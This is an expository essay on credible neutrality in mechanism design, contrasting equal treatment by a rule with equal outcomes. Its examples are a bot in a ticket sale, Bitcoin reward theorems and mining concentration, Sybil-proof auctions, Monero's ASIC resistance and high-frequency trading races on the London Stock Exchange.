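# Procedural neutrality and outcome neutrality when participants differ greatly in capability

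## What credible neutrality means, and two ways a rule can be neutral

Credible neutrality is a standard for rules that distribute money, goods or power among many people. A rule meets the standard when anyone who reads it can easily see that it favours no particular person. The term comes from blockchains, where strangers rely on shared software that no bank or government runs. Vitalik Buterin (2020), a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, gave the usual definition in an essay on the website Nakamoto. The Ethereum Foundation (2026), a non-profit that supports Ethereum's development, still uses the term, calling itself a "credibly neutral steward" in its mandate. Its *Ethereum for Governments and Institutions* (2026) recommends "credibly neutral infrastructure" to public bodies, meaning a network whose software enforces the rules free of human discretion and outside pressure.

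Such a rule can have very lopsided results. If it pays whoever arrives first, the fastest participant gets the money, and everyone may know in advance who that is. The problem occurs in Bitcoin mining, on stock exchanges, in the competition to build Ethereum's blocks and in the transaction queue of Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum. It also occurred in Boston's former system for assigning children to public schools, and it occurs where AI agents bargain on people's behalf. Participants in each setting face the same rule but differ greatly in capability, which can mean speed, computing power, information, strategic skill or a stronger AI model.

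### Mechanisms and blockchains

Economists call a rule of this kind, together with the incentives it creates, a mechanism. It turns inputs from many people into a decision they care about. In an auction, the inputs are bids, and the output is who gets the item and what the buyer pays. In an election, the inputs are votes, and the output is who wins seats. Buterin also counts private property as a mechanism. Its inputs are owners' sales and gifts, and its output is a record, often only implicit, of who may decide what happens to each object. He is less sure about likes and retweets, which determine who sees what but have no built-in reward, so on a strict definition they might be only an algorithm. In his account, a mechanism works well when it picks the best outcome given what the participants want and gives them a reason to take part honestly, and neutrality is an additional requirement.

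Several of his examples involve blockchains. A blockchain is a ledger of transactions that many computers hold in identical copies. As *Blockchain Technology Overview* (Yaga, Mell and colleagues, 2018) explains, users sign their transactions cryptographically, and the network groups these into blocks. Each block contains a digital fingerprint (a hash) of the block before it, so nobody can alter an old entry without detection. In Bitcoin, miners settle which block comes next by competing to solve a puzzle. They keep changing a number in the block until the block's hash falls below a target. Nobody knows a shortcut, so they guess as fast as they can. In a small demonstration by Yaga and colleagues, a computer took 10,730,896 guesses and 54 seconds to find a hash with six leading zeros, and 934,224,175 guesses and an hour and 18 minutes to find one with seven. The first miner to solve the puzzle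 publishes the block and collects a reward. This method is called proof of work.

Ethereum worked the same way when Buterin wrote, but on 15 September 2022 it replaced miners with validators under a system called proof of stake, according to *The Merge* in Ethereum's documentation. Each validator has at least 32 ETH (ether, Ethereum's currency) on deposit. Every twelve seconds, a pseudo-random draw picks one validator to propose a block, with odds that depend on the size of the deposit, as the documentation explains in *Block proposal*. Buterin's phrase "mines a block" therefore no longer describes Ethereum, though it still describes Bitcoin.

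Both networks are permissionless. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, uses the word for blockchains that are open to anyone with internet access, where nobody needs prior approval to publish blocks and an account is typically a pseudonym with no firm link to a real person. Someone who needs no approval may still lack the means to take part. The Ethereum Foundation says anyone "with a consumer-grade computer and 32 ETH" can become a validator. Some people in Ethereum's own circles want a stricter definition. The Trustless Manifesto, described in Blockworks' *Ethereum's 'Trustless Manifesto' and the return to first principles*, warns against Ethereum's growing dependence on intermediaries and does not count a system as permissionless "when only the privileged can participate".

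### The definition and its four rules

Buterin notes that people object when a blockchain project allots coins to recipients its developers picked, yet the same people often accept that Bitcoin and Ethereum give miners newly created coins worth billions of dollars. He attributes this apparent inconsistency partly to confusion, but he thinks the intuition also reflects something real, which he calls credible neutrality. A mechanism is credibly neutral if it is easy to see from its design that it "does not discriminate for or against any specific people".

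| Credibly neutral | Not credibly neutral |
| --- | --- |
| Anyone who mines a block gets 2 ETH | Bob gets 1000 coins, because we know how much code he has written |
| Any post that five people flag as bad disappears | Any post that the moderators find prejudiced against blue-eyed people disappears |
| The government grants a 20-year monopoly on any invention | The government appoints a committee to share out $1 billion among people trying to cure cancer |

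Bob may well deserve his coins. Buterin allows that he could be a great developer on whom the project depended, but somebody had to make that judgement. It is easier to verify who is a miner than who is a developer, and most attempts to identify the developers soon lead to accusations of favouritism.

A mechanism is credibly neutral only if people can see that it is neutral. The designer's good faith is not enough, because a mechanism shared by strangers survives only if they expect one another to stay. Each of them must be able to see that it is fair and that the others can see this too, which game theorists call common knowledge. Buterin holds that even a relatively uneducated observer should be able to recognise the neutrality, including in the face of hostile propaganda.

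He gives four rules for building such a mechanism:

1. Write no specific people and no specific outcomes into it.
2. Publish the code, and let the public verify that it runs as written.
3. Keep it simple.
4. Do not change it too often.

Under the ban on specific outcomes, Bob can still grow rich and prejudiced posts can still sink from view, but Buterin wants such results to emerge from what the participants do. In a market, for example, customers reveal whose widgets are useless when they stop buying them. Most of the information in the output should come from the inputs, and little of it from the designer. The inputs can stay private even when the public verifies the result, because cryptographic proofs can let anyone check it without learning who submitted what.

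Simplicity matters because complexity makes it easier for a designer to hide favours. With fifty interacting parameters, she can probably find settings that produce any result she likes; with one or two, this is much harder. Buterin concedes that even a simple rule can privilege a very broad group, such as "the rich", but simplicity makes it difficult to target a narrow one. Time also helps, since a designer cannot know who will be in a position to benefit years later. Buterin calls this a "veil of ignorance", borrowing the philosophers' term for choosing rules without knowing one's own place under them. His fourth rule discourages frequent revision because each change lets the designer use fresh knowledge of where her friends and enemies stand.

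### What Buterin concedes

Buterin's definition requires a credibly neutral mechanism to treat people fairly only as far as that is possible in a world where "everyone's capabilities and needs are so different". He adds that "neutrality is never total". His first example is his own model case, block rewards, which favour people whose connections give them access to hardware and cheap electricity. He says capitalism favours the rich and well-organised interests over poor people and those who depend heavily on public goods. He also argues that a mechanism for correcting coordination failures has to assume something about what those failures are, so it disadvantages people whose difficulties its designer underestimated. He concludes that neutrality comes in degrees and that some mechanisms are much more neutral than others, but he offers no way to measure how neutral a mechanism is.

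Buterin also distinguishes narrow-sense from broad-sense neutrality. At the time, every miner got the same reward for a block (12.5 bitcoin, or 2 ETH), and every developer got only thanks. This was neutral in the narrow sense because it treated everyone within each group equally, but it sacrificed broad-sense neutrality because it treated the two groups very unequally. Buterin doubts that the last 20 percent of miners do more for a blockchain than its developers. If a community accepts only extremely neutral mechanisms, it will solve only the problems for which such mechanisms are easy to build, and its other needs will go without systematic support. This distinction concerns different kinds of work and need, whereas the remark about cheap electricity compares strong and weak miners under the same reward.

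A credibly neutral mechanism must therefore also solve the problem, a requirement Buterin calls efficacy. A mechanism can be "both credibly neutral and terrible", as critics often say of patents. If nobody has yet found a neutral mechanism, he would accept an imperfectly neutral one in the short term. His examples include developer rewards that expire and a central check that each account represents a unique human. He prefers these stopgaps to have limits, such as a payment that fades away unless people explicitly renew it.

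### Ten tickets and a bot

Suppose a theatre sells ten tickets online, first come, first served, with no limit per buyer. Nine people and a bot want them. The bot requests all ten within a millisecond of the opening and gets them before any person can react. The rule doesn't name any participant, but because the bot is so much faster than the others, everyone can predict that it will get the tickets.

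The sale has procedural neutrality because the rule applies identically to everyone and names no person and no favoured result. One exact form of this idea is anonymity, which here does not mean hiding one's identity. It requires that if two participants swap requests, their results swap and nothing else changes. For Ann, one of the nine, let *a*(Ann) be her request, meaning how many tickets she asks for and when the request arrives, and let *x*(Ann) be the number she gets. The rule works out every *x* from the list of requests alone, so if *a*(Ann) and *a*(bot) change places, *x*(Ann) and *x*(bot) do too, and Ann gets ten tickets. The sale therefore satisfies anonymity. But anonymity only constrains what the rule does with the requests it receives, and Ann has no way of sending a request in a millisecond. The bot's advantage is the set of requests it can make. More generally, capability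 is whatever lets a participant do better while the rule stays fixed.

The sale lacks outcome neutrality. A rule is outcome neutral if its results do not systematically favour some participants or options over others. People interpret this in several ways, including as equal shares or equal chances. Equal shares would mean one ticket each, while equal chances would allow one person to win all ten, as long as every participant was equally likely to be that person. The theatre's sale provides neither.

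The theatre can take away the bot's speed advantage without mentioning bots in its rule. It could accept entries for an hour, put one slip per entrant into a hat and draw a slip for each ticket, returning the slip every time. Entering faster no longer helps, and each of the ten entrants can expect one ticket on average. The bot's best response is to enter under invented names. With *k* slips against the nine honest ones, it can expect 10*k*/(9 + *k*) tickets, which is one if *k* is 1, a little over five if *k* is 10, and more than nine if *k* is 100. The draw still treats every slip alike, but it now rewards the ability to invent names instead of speed.

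When one participant poses as many to gain more from a rule, computer scientists call it a Sybil attack. Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack*, showed how hard the attack is to prevent when no central authority vouches for identities. Two strangers can then directly prove that they are separate participants only by performing a task that one could not do alone, such as solving two computational puzzles within a time limit. The task must be light enough for the weakest participant the system wants to admit, so an attacker with ρ times that participant's resources can pass as at least ρ participants. If the system tests identities one after another, the attacker can reuse the same resources to create an unlimited number of identities. Douceur concludes that a large system could exclude the attack only under conditions that nobody can realistically assume or enforce, such as near-equal resources among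 participants.

A permissionless network doesn't check identities, so it cannot safely give each account an equal turn. Yaga and colleagues explain that round robin, in which computers take turns publishing blocks, suits networks that vet their members, but in an open network a malicious operator could keep adding computers to get more turns. Proof of work and proof of stake instead tie influence to computing power and money, which a user cannot increase by opening more accounts. Similarly, for applications on Ethereum that need protection only against fake accounts, the Ethereum Foundation would have users post a deposit or prove that they hold some ETH, without identifying themselves. These protections count resources rather than people, so under simple proof of stake, in Yaga and colleagues' example, a user with 42 percent of the stake gets to publish 42 percent of the blocks.

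This raises two questions. The first is whether a rule is still credibly neutral if it names nobody but everybody can foresee that the most capable will win. Buterin's definition and his remark about cheap electricity seem to support different answers. The second is whether neutrality about outcomes is a coherent aim for a mechanism at all, since it can be interpreted in more than one way even when the mechanism only allocates ten theatre tickets, and philosophers distinguish further kinds of neutrality.

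## Mining rewards: equal treatment pays in proportion to computing power

In his essay on Nakamoto, Buterin used the block reward, which Bitcoin still pays its miners, as his model of a neutral rule. Every miner receives the same amount per block, but some find far more blocks than others, and the difference is easy to calculate.

Every guess at the mining puzzle has the same tiny chance of being right. Suppose three miners make 60, 30 and 10 guesses per second. The largest miner makes 60 of every 100 guesses, so it has a 60 percent chance of making the first correct one. In general, if miner *i* has computing power *h<sub>i</sub>*, measured in guesses per second, its chance of winning the next block is *h<sub>i</sub>* / Σ*h<sub>j</sub>*, its own power divided by the total power of all miners. If the reward is one unit, this fraction is also the miner's expected reward.

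Like the theatre's ticket sale, this rule satisfies anonymity. A designer might still want to keep the equal treatment but pay miners with more computing power a little less.

### Gentler formulas and false identities

Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2019), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards*, worked out which reward formulas are available to a blockchain. The race to solve the puzzle produces proportional rewards by itself, but they describe a way to divide rewards differently. The software also accepts partial solutions, which are easier to find and therefore much more common. It counts each miner's partial solutions to estimate that miner's computing power, and can then divide the reward by almost any formula the designer likes.

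A formula gentler on small miners pays each miner in proportion to the square root of its power. The three miners would then get about 47, 33 and 19 percent. The formula depends only on power, not on who the miner is, but the largest miner can exploit it by splitting its power among several accounts. With six accounts of power 10, its share rises to about 69 percent, compared with 60 percent under the proportional rule. With sixty accounts of power 1, it gets 87 percent, and the smallest miner, whom the formula was meant to help, drops below 5 percent. If all three miners split into accounts of equal size, their shares return to 60, 30 and 10 percent. Proof of stake has the same weakness. According to *FairWave* (2026), a proposal for a new consensus protocol, splitting a deposit among *K* identities under square-root weighting multiplies its total weight by √*K*.

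Formulas that favour the strong have the opposite problem, because they reward miners for merging. If rewards are proportional to the square of computing power, the miners get 78, 20 and 2 percent. The two smaller ones can then merge into a single miner with power 40 and collect 31 percent instead of 22. If they divide this in proportion to their power, both are better off.

| Formula | Power 60 | Power 30 | Power 10 | How miners can beat it |
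| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal shares | 33% | 33% | 33% | The largest opens six accounts and gets 75% |
| Square root of power | 47% | 33% | 19% | The largest opens six accounts and gets 69% |
| Proportional to power | 60% | 30% | 10% | Neither splitting nor merging helps |
| Square of power | 78% | 20% | 2% | The two smaller miners merge and get 31% |

Chen and colleagues prove that the proportional rule is the only one that survives both kinds of manipulation, given some basic requirements. Their theorem concerns risk-neutral miners, meaning miners who care only about their average reward. It has five conditions:

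1. **Non-negativity.** No miner has to pay in.
2. **Symmetry.** Rewards depend on the miners' power and not on their names (their public keys). This is the anonymity condition.
3. **Strong budget balance.** The rewards add up to exactly the one unit available.
4. **Sybil-proofness.** A miner cannot raise its total expected reward by dividing its power among several accounts.
5. **Weak collusion-proofness.** If several miners merge and share the proceeds according to power, at least one of them does not gain.

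In the example, the miners have power 6, 3 and 1, counted in units of ten. The proof starts with ten separate miners of power 1. By symmetry and budget balance, each gets a tenth of the reward.

Now suppose one miner of power 6 replaces six of them. If the rule paid this miner more than six tenths, the six separate miners would all have gained by merging, which condition 5 forbids. If the rule paid it less, the miner would gain by splitting into six, which condition 4 forbids. So it must get six tenths, and the other four miners share the rest equally. Next, suppose one miner of power 3 replaces three of those four. Splitting either large miner gives a case with only one large miner, where the rewards are already known, so the same argument gives the two large miners six tenths and three tenths. The last miner gets the remaining tenth. Chen and colleagues extend this argument by induction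 to every list of whole-number powers.

Chen and colleagues also relax the third condition, so that the protocol may keep part of the reward. With a somewhat stricter ban on profitable mergers, the only rules that qualify pay *c* · *h<sub>i</sub>* / Σ*h<sub>j</sub>*, where *c* lies between 0 and 1, depends only on the total power and never falls as that total rises. Everyone's reward shrinks by the same factor, so a miner with power 60 still gets six times as much as one with power 10. Under the original, weaker ban on mergers, they found another rule that qualifies, but it is worse for weak miners because once one miner has more than half of the total power, all the others get nothing.

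Leshno and Strack (2020), in *Bitcoin*, derive the same rule from three axioms: miners are anonymous, have no incentive to consolidate, and have no incentive to pose as several miners. They show that any protocol with these properties must have Bitcoin's reward scheme. *Anonymized risk sharing* (2022) points out that these axioms concern probabilities of winning, and that Leshno and Strack study miners who work alone instead of in pools.

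All four formulas in the table treat miners symmetrically, so equal treatment alone does not require rewards to be proportional to computing power. The proportional rule follows only when miners must also be unable to gain by splitting into several accounts or merging into one. The network needs this second condition because it cannot tell one miner with six accounts from six miners. A network that checked identities could use the square-root formula, but somebody would have to decide who counts as a separate person.

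### Cheap electricity

The theorem takes each miner's power as given, but miners buy their power, and some can buy it more cheaply than others. In *Bitcoin: A Natural Oligopoly*, Arnosti and Weinberg (2018) model how much each miner invests, given its own cost per unit, when all miners compete for a prize of fixed size under the proportional rule. If costs are equal, everyone invests the same amount. If miner *j* has lower costs than an active miner *i*, then *j* has a market share of at least 1 − *c<sub>j</sub>*/*c<sub>i</sub>*, where *c* is cost per unit of power. A miner whose costs are 20 percent below those of an active rival therefore controls at least 20 percent of all mining power.

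This follows from how miners decide when to stop investing. If the prize is 1, the total power is *Q* and a miner's share of it is *s*, an extra unit of power raises the miner's expected reward by (1 − *s*)/*Q*. The miner keeps investing until this equals the unit's cost, *c*, which gives *s* = 1 − *cQ*. A rival with a higher cost, *c<sub>i</sub>*, therefore has a positive share only if *Q* is below 1/*c<sub>i</sub>*. In that case, the share of the cheaper miner, whose cost is *c<sub>j</sub>*, must be greater than 1 − *c<sub>j</sub>*/*c<sub>i</sub>*.

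The effect is large when there are many competitors. If a hundred miners have equal costs and one more has costs 20 percent lower, the same formula gives the low-cost miner nearly 21 percent of the computing power and each of the others 0.8 percent, a ratio of about 26 to 1. So even though rewards are proportional to computing power, they can be far out of proportion to the difference in cost that produced them. Economies of scale make this worse. If rewards grow with investment raised to an exponent α greater than 1, Arnosti and Weinberg find that the market can support at most α/(α − 1) miners, which is eleven when α is 1.1.

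These results come from a simple model with a fixed prize, but mining is also concentrated in practice. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Scarcity Is Not Enough*, cite measurements in which Bitcoin's four largest mining pools routinely controlled more than half of its computing power. They argue that the cause is the resource itself. Mining machines can be divided among accounts, combined, transferred and reused for the next block, so someone who buys enough of them once can keep the influence of many participants for years without paying again each period. They conclude that redesigning the consensus rules cannot by itself remove concentration.

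For Bitcoin, this conclusion covers only part of the cost. Miners have to buy electricity again for every block, so Maleki and colleagues treat it separately. They propose basing influence instead on something nobody can stockpile or hand over, such as a person taking part in real time. But this works only if people cannot sell their credentials, share them, or let automated agents use them.

### Risk and mining pools

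A small miner gets its fair share only on average. Bitcoin produces a block about every ten minutes, so a miner with a millionth of the power would wait around 19 years on average for its first reward. Few people would accept that, so most miners join pools, which combine their members' power and divide the rewards.

Chen and colleagues show that this problem goes beyond Bitcoin's formula. They call a miner risk-averse if doubling a reward less than doubles its value to the miner. Suppose two such miners each have 10 percent of the computing power, and each values a reward at its square root. Alone, each has a 10 percent chance of a full reward of 1, worth 0.10. If they form a pool, they have a 20 percent chance of a reward that they split in half, worth 0.2 × √0.5, or about 0.14, to each. They earn the same amount on average either way, but both are better off in the pool.

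A rule could discourage pooling by paying a combined miner less than its two halves would earn separately, but then every large miner would gain by splitting in two. Chen and colleagues conclude that if all miners are equally risk-averse and each block's reward goes entirely to one miner, no symmetric rule that pays anything can make both splitting and merging unprofitable while staying within its budget. Leshno and Strack also report an impossibility result for risk-averse miners.

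Buterin (2014) described in *On Stake* how the mining pool GHASH.io directed more than 40 percent of Bitcoin's computing power for a month and briefly passed 50 percent. Members then left, and its share fell to 35 percent.

A blockchain can reduce the need for pools by dividing each block's reward itself, according to the partial solutions each miner has found. Income then becomes almost steady, and attitudes to risk no longer matter. Chen and colleagues show that the proportional rule is again the only one that meets all the conditions. The software still picks one miner at random to write the block. *Parallel Proof-of-Work with Concrete Bounds* (2022) describes a similar protocol, in which each block requires several smaller puzzle solutions and each solution can earn a reward. This should make income less volatile and reduce the pressure to form pools, according to the paper, but the paper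 does not claim to show that miners would always want to follow the protocol. Average shares stay the same under such designs, so the miner with power 10 still gets a tenth of the rewards, but more reliably.

### When participants report what they want

In mining, the network can measure what each participant contributes. Many other mechanisms have to rely on what people say, and there false identities restrict the designer even more. Pan, Mazorra and colleagues (2024), in *On Sybil-Proof Mechanisms*, consider the sale of one item to bidders who alone know what it is worth to them. They impose these conditions:

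- A bidder to whom the item is worth nothing never has to pay.
- The mechanism always hands out the whole item.
- It treats bidders symmetrically.
- Nobody gains by misreporting their value, whatever the others bid.
- Nobody gains by adding a false bidder.

Only a second-price auction with symmetric tie-breaking satisfies all of them. The highest bidder gets the item and pays the second-highest bid, and tied bidders have equal chances of winning.

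The main idea of the proof is that a bidder can use false names to exploit any chance of winning left to lower bidders. Suppose the item is worth 100 to Ann and 50 to everyone else, and the rule always leaves the others a combined 20 percent chance of winning. Ann can enter a second time under a false name, bid 50 and gain part of that chance. To deter her, each additional low bidder must reduce her expected gain by at least 50 × 0.2/*n*, where *n* is the number of bidders before the addition. These reductions add up without limit as *n* grows, because the series 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … does. But Ann's gain starts at 100 at most and cannot fall below zero, so the rule cannot keep leaving the others 20 percent as more bidders join. Pan and colleagues then show that the higher bidder must always win even when there are only two, and they extend this result to any number of bidders.

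This is consistent with the results about mining. Pan and colleagues note that a mechanism that awards chances and charges everyone in proportion to their bids fails only the condition on honest reporting. Mining works roughly this way, with electricity as the payment. Weaker participants also do better in mining than in the auction, since a miner with a tenth of the computing power still wins one block in ten, whereas the second-highest bidder never wins.

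A mechanism can avoid the theorem's restriction by holding a lottery among all bidders above a threshold, if a false name only has to be unprofitable on average when everyone else bids honestly under one name. The theorem also doesn't apply to sales of several identical items where each bidder wants just one, such as a ticket sale where nobody needs two seats.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Sybil-Proofness of Generalized Adaptive Clinching and Implications for Blockchain Mechanism Design* that another auction, the adaptive clinching auction, also resists false identities. In this auction, the price of a divisible good rises gradually, and a bidder secures some of it whenever the others' remaining demand no longer covers the supply. The proof assumes that bidders have limited budgets and that a bidder's identities cannot together declare more money than the bidder has. A blockchain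 can enforce the second condition by requiring deposits. More than one bidder can receive some of the good, but the size of a bidder's budget still matters.

### Monero and the search for a fairer puzzle

A designer who has to keep the formula proportional can still change what counts as computing power. Bitcoin miners use ASICs (application-specific integrated circuits), single-purpose chips that solve Bitcoin's puzzle far more efficiently than an ordinary computer. Trail of Bits' *State of the Art Proof-of-Work* (2019) explains that once such a chip exists for a puzzle, mining on ordinary processors stops being worthwhile. *Is Ethereum's ProgPoW ASIC Resistant?* distinguishes two responses. Developers can design a puzzle that suits general-purpose hardware, or keep altering the puzzle so that manufacturers lose their investment in each new chip.

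Monero, a cryptocurrency designed for privacy, has tried both. In February 2018, dEBRYUNE and dnaleor announced on behalf of the project, in *PoW change and key reuse*, that it would react swiftly to any threat from ASICs and would consider slightly modifying the puzzle at every hard fork, an upgrade that older software cannot follow. According to *RandomX*, an explainer on a personal website, the project then changed the puzzle in April 2018, October 2018 and March 2019. A group called Monero Original planned to keep the old chain running after the first change, according to an announcement reproduced in Brave New Coin's *Is Monero forking*.

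Monero then switched to RandomX, a puzzle designed around the strengths of ordinary processors. Its former lead Riccardo Spagni, posting on Hacker News as fluffypony, gave the reason: "We just got tired of tweaking things to prevent ASICs." Another user in the thread called the history of such puzzles "long and mostly unsuccessful". That user had not examined RandomX, and thought that it might have worked or that mining might have become too unprofitable for anyone to build a chip.

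Even if RandomX keeps ASICs out, some miners are still much stronger than others. According to the explainer, AMD's Ryzen processors do best because they have large caches of fast on-chip memory. Criminals who mine on hijacked computers also benefit, because the puzzle suits ordinary machines. A person interviewed in *Inside Monero's 'Last Ditch Effort' to Block Crypto Mining ASICs* called Monero "by far the most illicitly mined cryptocurrency" and said that RandomX would not prevent this.

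In August 2025 the blockchain network Qubic directed its miners' computers at Monero and claimed a "51% takeover". Lee and Kim (2025), in *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero*, found that Qubic produced 23.38 percent of blocks on average. Its share approached or briefly passed 50 percent in some hours but never reached 51 percent over a whole day. Qubic also held back blocks to displace those of other miners. This made the network discard longer runs of blocks than usual, but Qubic earned no more than it would have by mining honestly.

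Zawy (2025), in *Qubic attack on Monero*, blames ASIC resistance for the attack, arguing that general-purpose machines make a network less secure because their owners can use them to earn money elsewhere, while the owner of a Bitcoin ASIC has little other use for it. This drawback is plausible, but one campaign that never held a lasting majority is weak evidence for it. GHASH.io's brief majority also shows that specialised hardware does not prevent concentration in pools.

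Buterin's fourth rule is meant to stop designers from aiming a revision at people whose position they already know. Monero's three changes in about a year are hard to reconcile with that rule, because they were aimed at such people. A similar plan for Ethereum, published in Ethereum Improvement Proposals and now marked stagnant, aimed to "break existing ASIC-based miners" and referred to a particular machine already on sale. The new puzzle would not have named anyone, but its designers knew whose product would stop working.

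Monero's developers could reply that they had announced the policy in advance and would have applied it to any manufacturer. That makes favouritism less likely, but they still had to decide when a threat existed and which modification would defeat it. RandomX fits the fourth rule better because it was meant to end the repeated adjustments. It still favours people with many good processors over people with few, but Buterin's standard tolerates this advantage because the favoured group is broad enough.

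## Stock exchanges: first come, first served among high-frequency traders

Most stock exchanges process messages in the order they arrive, so when several firms want the same trade, the fastest gets it. This rule applies to everyone, but a trading firm that is slightly slower than its rivals may win almost nothing. Bitcoin also applies one rule to everyone, yet a miner with a tenth of the computing power can expect about a tenth of the rewards.

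High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within tiny fractions of a second, therefore spend heavily on speed. In 2010 Spread Networks completed a nearly straight fibre-optic cable between New York and Chicago, at an estimated cost of $300 million. It cut the round trip for a message from 16 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) to 13. An early draft of *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2013) reports that microwave links soon cut the time to 8.5 milliseconds and made the cable obsolete. Firms now measure their advantages in microseconds (millionths of a second) and even nanoseconds (billionths).

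### How a race works

Exchanges usually use a continuous limit order book. A limit order specifies a share, a quantity, a direction (buy or sell) and the worst price the trader will accept. If nobody wants to trade at that price yet, the order waits in the book until someone does or its owner cancels it. When a matching order arrives, they trade at the waiting order's price. The waiting order with the best price trades first, and if prices are equal, the oldest trades first. The exchange processes new orders and cancellations one at a time, in order of arrival, which economists call serial processing. Like the theatre's ticket sale, this rule satisfies anonymity.

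Some firms keep offers to buy and to sell in the book at all times, so that investors can trade immediately. This is called supplying liquidity. Suppose a share is worth 100 pence, and firm A offers to buy 1,000 shares at 99.5 pence and to sell 1,000 at 100.5. The gap of one penny is the bid-ask spread, and A earns half of it on every share an investor buys or sells. A race can then go as follows:

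1. News that everyone can see raises the share's value to 104 pence. The news may simply be another price, such as a jump in stock index futures in Chicago.
2. A's offer to sell at 100.5 pence is now stale. Whoever buys the 1,000 shares gains 3.5 pence on each, or £35 in total.
3. A sends a message to cancel the offer. At the same moment, firms B, C, D and E each send an order to buy at 100.5 pence.
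4. The exchange processes the five messages one at a time. If A's comes first, A escapes the loss. If B's comes first, B gets the shares, and the exchange tells A that it was too late to cancel and the other three that their orders failed.

Traders call this sniping, and economists call it latency arbitrage. If the five firms have identical technology, each has a one in five chance of being first, so A loses four races in five. With *N* firms, the liquidity supplier loses with probability (*N* − 1)/*N*, as Budish explains in his conference slides, *The Case for Frequent Batch Auctions* (2023).

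### Why competition does not remove the profit

In the race above, one firm makes £35 even though all five learn the news at the same time. Traders who beat the market normally know something that others do not. In the published version of *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) attribute this profit to the design of the market. An exchange that treats time as continuous and processes messages one at a time always puts one message first, however small the margin.

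Competition might still be expected to drive the profit down to nothing. A small calculation shows why it doesn't. Suppose A quotes one share at a time. In an average minute, seven investors trade with A, and one piece of news moves the share's value by 4 pence. Let *h* be half the spread. A earns 7*h* from the investors and loses 4 − *h* in four races out of five. Each sniper wins 4 − *h* in one race out of five. Since any of these firms could take either role, both must pay equally well:

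7*h* − 0.8 × (4 − *h*) = 0.2 × (4 − *h*)

This gives *h* = 0.5, a spread of one penny. Each firm expects to earn 0.7 pence a minute, whether it supplies liquidity or snipes. The general condition, from Budish's slides, is

λ<sub>invest</sub> · *s*/2 = λ<sub>jump</sub> · Pr(*J* > *s*/2) · E(*J* − *s*/2 | *J* > *s*/2)

Here λ<sub>invest</sub> is how often investors arrive, λ<sub>jump</sub> is how often the value jumps, *J* is the size of a jump and *s* is the spread. The left side is what investors pay through the spread, and the right side is the total profit available from stale quotes. In the example, both are 3.5 pence a minute.

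Neither the firms' speed nor their number appears in this formula. If every firm doubles its speed, races become shorter but the prize stays the same. If more firms enter, each gets a smaller share of the same prize, and firms keep entering until each share only just covers a firm's spending on speed. The firms then spend the whole 3.5 pence on cables, chips and engineers, and investors pay for all of it. Budish and colleagues call this a prisoner's dilemma because the firms would all be better off if none invested in speed, but each has a reason to invest regardless of what the others do.

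The same model explains why large trades cost so much. If A offers 10,000 shares instead of 1,000, snipers will take all 10,000 when the quote goes stale, but only a few investors want that many. Liquidity suppliers therefore offer fewer shares than they would without snipers.

To keep things simple, the model assumes that everyone can see exactly what the share is worth and that a firm can always sell it for that amount at no cost. But Budish and colleagues also found the predicted pattern in real prices. They compared two securities that both track the S&P 500 index of large American companies, a futures contract traded in Chicago and a fund traded in New York. Over a day or even a minute, the two prices move together almost perfectly, but at intervals of one millisecond their median correlation in 2011 was only 0.0073. Whenever one price moved before the other, the fastest trader could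 buy the cheaper security and sell the more expensive one. These opportunities arose about a thousand times a day and were worth around $75 million a year.

Heavy investment between 2005 and 2011 cut the median duration of these opportunities from 97 milliseconds to 7, but the median profit per unit traded stayed at about 0.08 index points. The evidence covers only one pair of securities, though competition should have been especially intense for that pair.

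### Measuring races in London

Researchers found it hard to measure races more widely because ordinary market data omit losing orders, which never change the order book. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, instead used a record of every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange, including failed attempts. Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, obtained the record using its legal powers. The record covers shares in the FTSE 350, an index of the 350 largest listed companies in the UK, on 43 trading days between August and October 2015, and contains about 2.2 billion messages.

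Aquilina and colleagues counted a race when at least two participants acted on the same share at the same price, at least one of them tried to trade, and some succeeded while others failed. The messages also had to arrive too close together for the second sender to have been reacting to the first. This window averaged about 200 microseconds and never exceeded 500. Coincidence explains very few of the races. A typical share in the FTSE 100, the index of the 100 largest companies, had 537 races per day. If messages arrived at random, it would have fewer than four pairs of potentially competing messages within 500 microseconds of each other per day.

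That is about one race a minute for each of these shares. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. Races in an average FTSE 100 share took up a total of 0.043 seconds of the trading day but accounted for 22 percent of trading volume. Across the FTSE 350, they accounted for 21 percent. The average race was worth only about £2. Roughly one race in five looked unprofitable a second later, so the news that sets off a race is less certain than in the model.

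Six firms won 82 percent of the FTSE 100 races and were the first loser in 85 percent. The same few firms were mostly racing one another, and which of them won could be close to chance. In about 4 percent of races, the winner's message had reached the exchange slightly after the loser's, and overtook it because of small random delays in the exchange's own computers. But firms outside this group rarely won at all. Aquilina and colleagues divide the six into four that mainly snipe and two that also supply a good deal of liquidity:

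| Group | Races won | Share of race volume taken | Share of race volume supplied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four of the six firms, mainly sniping | 54% | 57% | 11% |
| The other two, doing both | 28% | 22% | 31% |
| Everyone else | 18% | 21% | 58% |

The slower firms thus supplied most of the shares that others took in races. In the model, this can be rational. In the earlier example, a slow firm that supplies liquidity loses every race, which costs it 3.5 pence a minute, and earns 3.5 pence a minute from investors. It breaks even because the spread that investors pay is just wide enough to cover its losses. The fast firms make a profit before paying for their technology.

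### What the races cost

For every £10,000 of shares traded outside races, the races produced about 53 pence of profit, and investors paid a little over £3 through the spread. Dividing the profit by the spread suggests that ending the races would reduce the cost of liquidity by an estimated 17 percent, since suppliers would no longer have to recover their losses from sniping. The estimate depends heavily on how close together messages must arrive to count as a race. It falls to 7 percent with a window of 50 microseconds and rises to 42 percent with a window of 3 milliseconds.

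The worldwide figure of about $5 billion a year is extrapolated from London. Aquilina and colleagues divided London's race profits by its total trading volume, which gave a rate of 0.42 hundredths of a percent. Multiplying this rate by the value of shares traded on exchanges worldwide in 2018 produced an estimate of $4.8 billion. The estimate was $4.7 billion after also adjusting for how much prices fluctuated, and it ranged from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how a race was defined. For 2020, when the pandemic made markets unusually busy, the central estimates were $6.5 billion and $7 billion.

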